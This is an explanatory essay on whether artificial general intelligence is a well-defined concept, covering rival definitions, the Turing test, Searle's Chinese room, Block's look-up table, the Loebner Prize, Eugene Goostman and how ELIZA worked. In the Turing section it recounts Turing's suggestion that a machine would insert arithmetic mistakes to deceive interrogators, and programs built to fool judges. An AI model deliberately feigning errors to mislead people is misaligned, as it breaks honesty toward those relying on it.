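# Is artificial general intelligence a well-defined concept? The term, the Turing test and the habit of seeing minds in software

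## The question, and what a well-defined concept needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can competently do a wide range of tasks, often with the added condition that it matches humans at them. The term contrasts with narrow AI, a system that does well in one domain but cannot transfer its ability to others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. Several leading AI companies now give AGI as their goal, governments mention it in strategy papers, and in 2026 some scholars and executives announced that it had arrived. Whether they are right depends on what the term means as well as on what the machines can do.

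Most of the machines in dispute are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. "Human-level" means as good as humans at some set of tasks, so the term is undefined until somebody specifies which humans and which tasks. A human-level system need not be human-like, because it may reach that level by means quite unlike ours, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out. "Superintelligence" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect far better than humans in practically every domain.

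Whether GPT-5, an LLM that OpenAI released in August 2025, counts as AGI depends on the definition of AGI. That October, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divided cognition into ten components, each worth 10 per cent, and gave GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent. Its main weakness was storing long-term memories. Four months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, started from the idea of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They concluded that the leading LLMs, a class that includes GPT-5, already qualify.

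The two one-sentence definitions are nearly the same, but the verdicts differ because of details they leave out. Under the ten-part score, a system that gets zero on one component cannot exceed 90 per cent. Chen and colleagues instead look for evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation up to olympiad medals and PhD-level problems. They do not require the top tier, revolutionary discoveries, because few humans manage those. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, reports that they also think instant learning is more than anyone asks of an individual person. The two groups could therefore agree on every fact about GPT-5's memory and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

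Astronomers had a disagreement of this kind over Pluto. It stopped being a planet in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded it, though its mass and orbit had not changed. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds the same pattern in the 2023 dispute over the LLM GPT-4, in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it amounted to general intelligence. The choice of definition matters in practice because a verdict of AGI can move company valuations and trigger regulation or contractual rights.

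### Ambiguity, vagueness and incoherence

A term can be defective in three ways that critics of AGI often run together.

A term is ambiguous if it has several meanings. "Bank" is the usual example, and a speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying whether he means the river or the money. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion about AGI to people who use different definitions "without marking the difference". Ambiguity does the most harm when the meaning shifts in the middle of an argument. The philosopher Daniel Story accused Chen and colleagues of such a shift in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They define AGI by what humans can do. Yet when critics object that LLMs have no bodies, they answer that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio. Story replied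 that such an alien might be intelligent, but it would lack motor control, which humans have, and so would not be AGI on their own definition. His complaint holds only if motor control is a cognitive ability. Chen and colleagues treat it as separable from general intelligence, so their definition depends heavily on what counts as "cognitive".

A vague term, by contrast, has a single meaning but a blurred boundary. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet people use "bald" without difficulty. Where the law needs a sharp boundary, as with adulthood, legislators set one. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, and rely on clear cases such as humans, who have it, and pocket calculators, which do not.

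AGI is vaguer than baldness, though, because it has many dimensions. One imaginary system might score 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, and another 50 and 60. The first has the higher average, 60 to 55, if both subjects count equally, but the lower one, 50 to 57, if planning counts double. The vagueness therefore affects how systems rank as well as where the cut-off lies. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that for any model that yields a precise score, another that is about as plausible will yield a very different one.

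The most serious objection to a concept is that it is incoherent, meaning that nothing could fit it, as with a round square or the largest whole number. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) comes close to saying this of "human-level intelligence". It argues that the phrase fails to define a coherent property because humans differ widely and there is no canonical list of tasks, agreed way to add up abilities or fixed budget of resources for the comparison. But these problems make the phrase incomplete rather than contradictory, just as "to the left" is incomplete until someone says to the left of what. Hendrycks and colleagues specified a reference person, a list of abilities and a set of weights, and although their choices are debatable, a machine could meet the standard they set.

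Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, makes a better argument in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she said, because cognitive abilities trade off against one another. Young children's minds are still changing rapidly, which makes them fast learners but poor long-term planners. So if "general" means good at everything, nothing qualifies. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment. Most human plans, for example, would fail quickly on the sea floor. They keep the term by treating general intelligence as a matter of degree and defining it as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. People clearly have that ability to some degree, and a machine could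 too.

AGI would be a useless concept outright only if it were incoherent, and it could be incoherent only if "general" means unlimited. Because the term is ambiguous, the claim "AGI has arrived" is uninformative until the speaker names a definition. Vagueness is harmless when saying that an LLM is closer to AGI than a chess computer is, but it is a serious fault in a contract that depends on the day AGI arrives.

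### Kinds of definition, and what a test can show

In a stipulative definition, an author declares how they will use a word, as the astronomers did with "planet". Such a definition can be clumsy or convenient, but it cannot be false. An operational definition gives the procedure for deciding whether a term applies. For example, a liquid is acidic if it turns litmus paper red. A theoretical definition states what a thing is according to the best theory of it, as when chemists define water as H2O. This kind of definition can be false because it makes a claim about the thing itself.

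Most definitions of AGI look theoretical but are stipulative. Aguilera Briones takes the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and finds three hidden parameters in it: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The choice of these parameters largely determines whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones favours a remedy that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one made for a purpose, much as zoologists narrowed "fish" to exclude whales. The question then becomes what purpose a concept of AGI has to serve and which candidate serves it.

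AGI can have a theoretical definition only if general intelligence is one real property. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it is. They see no reason to think that vision, five-finger grasping, verbal puzzles and the reading of emotional cues belong to a single thing, and they call any measure that combines them an artificial composite. A composite can still be useful, as a cost-of-living index is, even though no fact of nature makes one basket of goods the correct one. But if AGI is a composite of this kind, nobody will discover its correct definition the way chemists discovered what water is made of.

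Tests add another requirement, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that current language models score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this does not establish human-level AGI. In people, solving the puzzles on these tests perhaps goes along with a wider set of abilities, which is why an employer can learn something about a person from a score. That correlation is a fact about humans, and a machine that solves the puzzles by other means may have none of the wider abilities. The bar exam has the same problem, and a higher score on either test would not fix it.

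Putting "AGI" in the name of a test doesn't help either. In an early version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver must work out the rule behind patterns of coloured squares. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said of that version in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that "There's nothing about ARC that's general." The third version puts the solver in unfamiliar game-like environments. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with the standard harness (the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act) and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says a near-perfect score is no proof of AGI, because the environments are bounded and have fixed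 mechanisms and goals.

Defining AGI as a certain test score would ensure that the test never measured the wrong thing, but the word would then mean only that a machine had reached that score. Nobody could infer from it that the machine can run an office or do a lawyer's job, which is the inference most people want the word for.

### Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism

Both sides in the debate accuse each other of bias towards the human, but they mean different errors, and one person can make both. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as beliefs, wishes or a self, to something that is not human. A user who reads "I am frightened" on a screen and concludes that the program feels fear has made this mistake, unless there is better evidence than the sentence. Anthropocentrism means using humans as the standard, and so missing or discounting abilities unlike ours, for example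 by dismissing a correct proof because no mathematician would have found it that way.

Sceptics usually say that people who see minds in software are anthropomorphising it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested to Scientific American that people would be slower to see minds in AI systems if their makers had called the goal "advanced complex information processing". Those who think AGI has arrived reply that the sceptics are being anthropocentric. Chen and colleagues argue that an LLM shouldn't need a body to count as intelligent. They point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whose intelligence nobody doubted because of this.

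Tim Maudlin, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, denies that the double standard is a bias. A large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could give all the right replies and have no intelligence. Output alone therefore cannot show whether something is intelligent, and how it produced that output is relevant evidence. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder on learning that the shop is full of convincing imitations. This is a good reply to anyone who judges by behaviour alone, but it does not justify ignoring behaviour. It also leaves open what kind of inner working would count as intelligence if ours is not the only kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel pursue that last point by asking why apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, are not the standard.

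### A dispute that better machines have not ended

Mitchell (2024), in an essay for *Science*, reported that AI researchers were still debating what AGI means "or whether it means anything coherent at all". One prominent researcher had called the concept unscientific. Mitchell's main concern was that AI researchers and cognitive scientists tend to understand intelligence differently. Many people in AI think of it as a single agent's power to optimise for a goal, which could in principle increase until the machine is superintelligent. Most cognitive scientists, on her account, would reject this single scale and see intelligence as a complex mixture of general and specialised capacities, mostly adapted to a particular niche. Many of them also doubt that the "cognitive" part can be separated from a body, emotions and a society. If they are right, human-level intelligence may not be a point on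 a single scale that a machine passes as it improves.

She expected long-term scientific investigation to settle the question in the end. There is a less hopeful view. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, over which competent speakers go on disagreeing without being confused. He gave seven conditions:

- The concept is appraisive: to apply it is to credit something with an achievement.
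- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
- Its content is open to revision as circumstances change.
- Each party knows that others contest its usage, and defends its own against theirs.
- All of them trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept.
- Their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or improve the original achievement.

Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" is appraisive, complex, open to revision and knowingly contested, but leaves open the question of a shared exemplar. Human beings are the obvious candidate, though Gopnik denies that even they have general intelligence. It is also hard to see what original achievement the rivalry between AI companies sustains. Even this partial fit supports the prediction that evidence of greater capability will not end the argument by itself.

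So far the prediction has held. Scores on the measure of Hendrycks and colleagues doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and much stronger systems have followed. Yet Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, still finds experts reaching opposite verdicts on LLMs because some use "intelligence" to mean performance and others use it to mean reasoning or efficiency. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, analysts at the consultancy Forrester classed it as an early form of competent AGI, according to Diario TI, while the AGI Society held that the published evidence did not yet support the claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement his company once imagined had not come. Part of the disagreement is due to missing evidence, since the AGI Society's review lists abilities for which it found no comparable tests of Astra. Someone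 could run those tests, but judging from the results whether Astra is AGI would still require a definition.

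## Turing's imitation game and what a pass was taken to show (1950 to 2014)

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the computer in the 1930s, opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He reasoned that if the meaning of "think" depended on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll would answer the question, which he thought was absurd. He replaced it with a question about a game to avoid having to define "think".

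A man, a woman and an interrogator play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, so the pass mark is the rate at which men deceive interrogators in the original version. In Turing's first description the other player seems to be the woman, but later he gives the part to a man. Most readers have settled on a simpler version, now called the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to a computer and a human of either sex and has to say which is which.

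Typing keeps physical and intellectual abilities apart. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's specimen dialogue the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem after 15 seconds, and takes half a minute to add 34,957 to 70,764. Its answer, 105,621, is too low by 100. Turing does not comment on the slip, but later in the paper he says a machine programmed for the game would put mistakes into its arithmetic to deceive the interrogator, because "deadly accuracy" would unmask it.

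Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would be right half the time, so he was predicting a machine that interrogators could still often detect. Contest organisers later treated this forecast as the pass mark, though it was not one.

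### What a pass would mean

Many readers, including the philosopher Ned Block, took Turing to be defining intelligence. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called the game an operational definition of thinking. On this view, a machine that passes the test is intelligent because "intelligent" means able to pass it.

Turing's text is evidence against reading the test as a definition of intelligence. He raised the objection that machines might do something that deserves the name of thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. He called it "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. A machine that fails may therefore still be intelligent, which would be impossible if the test were a definition. In a BBC discussion of 1952, which Proudfoot quotes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said that he did not want to give a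 definition of thinking and did not see that people needed to agree on one.

The philosopher James Moor thought that passing a rigorous test would be good evidence that a machine was intelligent, much like the evidence we have for other people, though a later poor performance could weaken it. Turing's comparison with a viva, or oral examination, fits this view. Examiners use one, he wrote, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why the line has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The candidate says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Somebody who had only memorised the poem would have trouble with these follow-up questions.

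The philosopher Diane Proudfoot also rejects Moor's reading. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020), she points out that Turing's colleague Max Newman took the rules to forbid going "behind the scenes" to criticise the machine's method, and that Turing agreed. Turing added that once people can see cause and effect in a brain, they stop regarding it as thinking and call it "donkey-work". If the game were an indirect way of learning about inner processes, looking at them directly ought to be better.

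Proudfoot's own reading starts from an earlier form of the game in Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. A weak chess player plays either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person who works through a program's rules with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing, who had tried something like this himself, introduced the experiment by remarking that how intelligent we consider a thing is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing's properties. Someone who has discovered the rules behind its behaviour will see no intelligence where another observer does. Proudfoot concludes that Turing thought of intelligence as many philosophers think of colour. On this view, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, just as an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions.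 That would explain why Turing tested the interrogator's reaction rather than setting the machine a list of tasks.

This reading relies heavily on one passage. Turing was describing what makes people regard a thing as intelligent, which need not be a theory of what intelligence is. His phrase "as much by" also means that the object's own properties matter as much as the observer. Even on the narrower reading, the remark implies that the result of such a test will depend partly on who the judges are and what they know about machines.

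The paper can also be read as an attempt to change how people speak. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and in the next sentence predicted that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes in *The Essential Turing* (2004), remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and thought Turing had meant the paper as propaganda. It can hardly have been only that, since Turing repeatedly called the game a test and also a "criterion" for thinking. His text best supports the view that, for real machines, success is reason enough to say that a machine thinks, but failure doesn't show that it can't. He expected ordinary usage to change once such machines existed.

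### Searle's Chinese room

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that if we have to feel a machine's thoughts to accept that it thinks, we should doubt other people's minds as well. He said we usually avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

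In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) gave a form of the objection that this reply does not meet. He was attacking what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a customer stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, it could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes and uses the rules to choose which ones to hand out in response. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and those going out are answers. With good enough rules, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word.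 A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so neither running the program nor passing the Turing test can be enough for understanding.

The most common reply to Searle was that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese without his being able to tell. Searle objects that the only evidence for this second understanding is the correct output, and whether that is good enough evidence is the point in dispute. His objection is fair, but he has no independent evidence that the whole system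 lacks understanding either. He infers it from what the man would report, and his critics deny that the man's report can settle what the whole system understands.

Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, agreed with him that conversation alone was not enough. In *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* (1991), he proposed a "Total Turing Test", in which the machine must also do everything that people do with their bodies. He thought the Chinese room argument failed against this version, but conceded that no test of behaviour could guarantee a mind. To those who repeated Turing's point about other people, Searle replied that his question was what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.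 He argued that understanding had to be more than a program and its output, because the room has both without understanding.

Searle assumes that the room answers every question as well as a Chinese speaker would. Anyone who defines AGI by the tasks a machine can do, as Chen and colleagues did in *Nature*, can therefore accept his argument and still count such a machine as AGI, provided it does enough of those tasks. The argument matters to people for whom "intelligence" also means understanding what one says.

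### Block's table

The look-up table that Tim Maudlin used to argue against judging by output comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block first made the Turing test easier to defend by removing the judge, who might be gullible or might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. He defined "conversational intelligence" as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described the look-up table, a machine that has this capacity but, he thought, no intelligence.

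Block imagines a huge team of programmers who write out every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one side talks sense. To keep the sensible side consistent, they might give the answers that his Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores all these conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further reply, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. Its answers are always sensible, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

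Block claims only that some ways of producing the right answers rule out intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot establish whether a machine is intelligent. He does not require the machine to work as we do, and allows that Martians might be intelligent even with quite different mental machinery.

The obvious difficulty is the size of the table. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters. Suppose that the judge has only the 26 letters and the space, which makes 27 symbols. Each of the 500 places can hold any of the 27, and a shorter message counts as one that ends in spaces. The number of possible messages is

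27⁵⁰⁰ = 10^(500 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10^(500 × 1.431) ≈ 10⁷¹⁶.

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but a judge may type gibberish, and the machine must have a reply ready. The figure covers only the opening message. To cover a second message too, the table needs about 10¹⁴³¹ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. In his own calculation, Block counted only meaningful twenty-word sentences, at a hundred per hour, and got 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

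In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a test a memorising machine could pass within the limits of physics. He calculated how much information a region of space and time can hold and how fast signals can cross it. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) summarises his conclusion that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

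The size of the table answers Block if a pass is meant as evidence of intelligence, but not if it is meant as the definition. Block replied in 1981 that his machine had only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to respond sensibly", then even an imaginary machine that responded sensibly would have to be intelligent, and his is not. But his example does not make a pass weaker evidence about real machines, just as a doctor reading an X-ray need not consider diseases that cannot exist. Turing seems to have meant the test in this practical sense, though others read a definition into it. When Newman remarked in 1952 that the Manchester computer could find the best move in chess by working through every variation, given thousands of millions of years, Turing answered that time was where "all the real technical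 difficulty" lay.

McDermott doubts that the distinction between possible and actual machines matters, and instead questions Block's comparison of the machine to a toaster. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could run the model in advance on every possible conversation and store the results in a table, much as programmers speed up software by calculating values beforehand. Nobody would have to invent Aunt Bertha's answers. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and anyone who credits the model with mental states could not dismiss the table without further argument. One can reply that the thinking took place earlier, while the model was running, but McDermott has still shown that the machine is less obviously stupid than Block's comparison suggests.

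### French's subcognitive questions

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (*Mind*, 1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that a machine could not pass the test, however clever it was, unless it had lived a human life. He proposed testing for associations that people have without being aware of them. For example, people recognise "butter" slightly faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such effects in volunteers beforehand and then check whether both witnesses show them. The interrogator could also ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear. People have never met either word, but their ratings tend to agree because the sounds evoke associations formed over years of language and experience.

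French made the point with a story about islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They agree that anything they cannot tell from a seagull on a radar screen can fly, but admit that something that fails this test may also be able to fly. The test never passes anything that cannot fly, but it fails helicopters, bats and most other birds. French thought the Turing test similarly detects human intelligence but misses other kinds, which amounts to a charge of anthropocentrism.

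Turing had conceded French's main point forty years earlier, when he allowed that a machine might think and still do badly in the game. French's argument refutes anyone who treats failure as proof that a machine lacks intelligence, but Turing did not treat it that way. Turing's rules also probably do not permit the bread-and-butter experiment, since his interrogator is an average person with a teleprinter and no laboratory data. The questions about cereal names do seem fair, but they exclude machines only if living a human life is the only way to acquire the associations. People leave traces of those associations in what they write, and in 2012 French himself suggested in *Science* that enormous records of human experience might allow a machine to answer such questions.

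Searle and Block argued that a machine with no understanding could pass the test, and French argued that an intelligent one could fail it. Block also remarked in passing that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a small set of stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" like those of ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that posed as a psychotherapist. This turned out to be the main problem when people began to run the test.

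### Prizes for trickery

The American businessman Hugh Loebner offered 100,000 dollars for the first program to pass the test, and a smaller prize each year for the most human-like entry. At the first contest, in Boston in November 1991, the organisers restricted each conversation to one topic and asked the judges not to set traps. The winner was PC Therapist, a program by Joseph Weintraub, which five of the ten judges took for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so a reply with no bearing on the question could pass as whimsy. Three judges mistook a human participant, Cynthia Clay, for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

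Shieber criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Turing's game is strong because the interrogator can ask about anything and follow up the answers, and the Boston rules had removed that freedom. He also thought the prize premature. If someone in Leonardo da Vinci's time had offered a yearly award for the best attempt at human flight, he suggested, the entrants would soon have given up on wings and put springs on their shoes. A prize for the year's most convincing program similarly encouraged people to work on evasions and jokes. The organisers dropped the restriction on topics in 1995, and Weintraub won again.

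The most famous result came in June 2014, at a University of Reading event held at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations, each with a program and a hidden human side by side. Ten of the judges, or 33 per cent, took a program called Eugene Goostman for the human. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

Eugene's makers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who spoke English as a second language. Judges could attribute grammatical mistakes, gaps in general knowledge or sudden changes of subject to the boy's age or his English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it answered somewhere between two and four, perhaps three. When he asked whether a shoebox was bigger than Mount Everest, it said it couldn't choose just then.

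The organisers took their 30 per cent threshold from Turing's forecast. Read literally, the forecast had come true about fourteen years late, since the judges were right 67 per cent of the time, though with only thirty judges chance could easily shift that figure by eight or nine points. Turing's standard for doing well, however, was how often a man deceives a judge in the original game, which nobody had measured. The contest also had poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence, because it measured how much ignorance judges would forgive in a foreign teenager during five minutes of small talk. The result depended heavily on what the judges were ready to believe, as Turing's 1948 remark had suggested.

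### If it can talk, it can do the rest

Few people concluded from Eugene's success that a machine could now practise law or run an office. Most critics blamed the contest, and many still trusted conversation as a test, saying that only a truly intelligent machine could pass if the conversation was long and the judges were experts.

The belief that conversation can test general intelligence goes back to Turing. He chose a question-and-answer format because it can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". A witness asked for the winning move in a chess game must be able to find it, and one asked to defend a sonnet must know something about poetry. If the interrogator can raise any subject, the witness seems to need general ability. Turing told *The Times* in 1949 that he saw no reason why a computer should not enter every field of the human intellect and "eventually compete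 on equal terms". Computer scientists later called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take everything that human intelligence involves, and unrestricted conversation was a standard example.

The 1950 paper itself reveals gaps in the inference. Turing's interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a witness could describe very well how to manage a building site without being able to manage one. Five minutes of typing also can't test whether the witness can keep a piece of work going for a month or learn a job from its mistakes. The witness also has to perform like an ordinary human, slips included. Loukides (2022) observes in *The Problem with Intelligence* that Turing cared more about whether a machine could behave like a human than about whether it could master many disciplines.

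These gaps mattered little in practice while programs still failed at conversation. People could keep expecting that the first machine able to talk freely about anything would also be able to do everything else, and they had no machine to check this on until language models arrived.

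## ELIZA, program names and the attribution of minds (1966 to 1987)

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, the program whose "bag of tricks" Block had mentioned, in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed a line back. In its best-known role, DOCTOR, it imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly turned patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum (1966) published the method in *ELIZA* because he wanted people to stop being impressed by the program. He wrote that once somebody explains such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away".

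### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA works from a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. The program looks up each word of the user's sentence from left to right. Keywords can have ranks, and the program starts with the rules of the highest-ranked keyword it finds. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. The rules for "I" might give "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind, so the program outputs a question about who in particular the user means.

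The rules come in two kinds. A decomposition rule splits the sentence into numbered parts. In these rules 0 stands for any number of words, so (0 YOU 0 ME) splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule builds the reply from those parts. With (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), the program replaces the 3 with part 3, "hate", and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

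The script Weizenbaum printed in *ELIZA* is complete enough for a reader to follow a sentence from his sample dialogue through every step. A young woman types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here."

1. The program finds no keyword before the comma, so it deletes "Well" and the comma.
2. It replaces "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here". "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the sentence contains no other.
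3. It tries the first pattern listed under "my", which is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0). This requires a word after "your" that the script tags as family, such as "mother" or "wife". "Boyfriend" has no such tag, so the pattern fails.
4. It tries the next pattern, (0 YOUR 0), which fits any sentence containing "your". Part 1 is empty, part 2 is "your" and part 3 is "boyfriend made you come here".
5. The first reassembly rule under that pattern is (YOUR 3), so the program prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

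The same steps would have turned "my glorp made me come here" into YOUR GLORP MADE YOU COME HERE, although the actual reply sounds like a therapist gently repeating a painful admission.

Her sentence also led to the cleverest moment in the dialogue. Because "my" was its highest-ranked keyword, the program stored a second version of the sentence in a queue, with a randomly chosen stock opening. Twelve exchanges later she typed only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, so the program printed the stored line, which asked whether this was connected with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". Any other input without a keyword would have produced the same line at that point, even though the line reads like an insight into the men in her life.

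Four of her remarks about her parents also seem to interest the therapist. The program prints a request to hear more about her family, a question about who else in the family takes care of her, the words "your father", and a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. These replies come from the four reassembly rules under the family pattern, in script order, because the program moves to the next rule each time the pattern fits.

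The method does produce nearly all of the published dialogue. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of the original code on an emulation of Weizenbaum's IBM 7094. Its output differed from the published conversation in two places, where that version lacked a function described in 1966. This version also crashes when someone types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

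### What Weizenbaum saw in his users

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum attributed ELIZA's success to users, who supply the knowledge and insight that make its replies sensible until the excuses they make for the program become too strained.

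In 1966 Weizenbaum reported that some users had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he added that first-time users were instructed to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never drop the pretence. When they did drop it, the replies quickly got worse, so the program relied on users cooperating as Weizenbaum had asked.

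The same paper contains the story that made ELIZA famous. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum called this an anecdote and thought it testified to the program's success in maintaining "the illusion of understanding". It is weak evidence for that, because people also want privacy when they write a diary, and she may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed.

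Later writers often assume the secretary was the young woman in the sample dialogue. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) could not confirm this or name either of them. It also found earlier versions of the dialogue with different wording. In one from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father; at the same point in the published text, she says she needs some help. The published conversation is therefore partly an edited demonstration.

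By 1976 Weizenbaum had drawn a much stronger conclusion, writing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Other reactions had also disturbed him. Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, mention therapists who suggested automated therapy and people who believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. He argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, including psychotherapy, even if computers can do them, but he did not conclude that AI was impossible.

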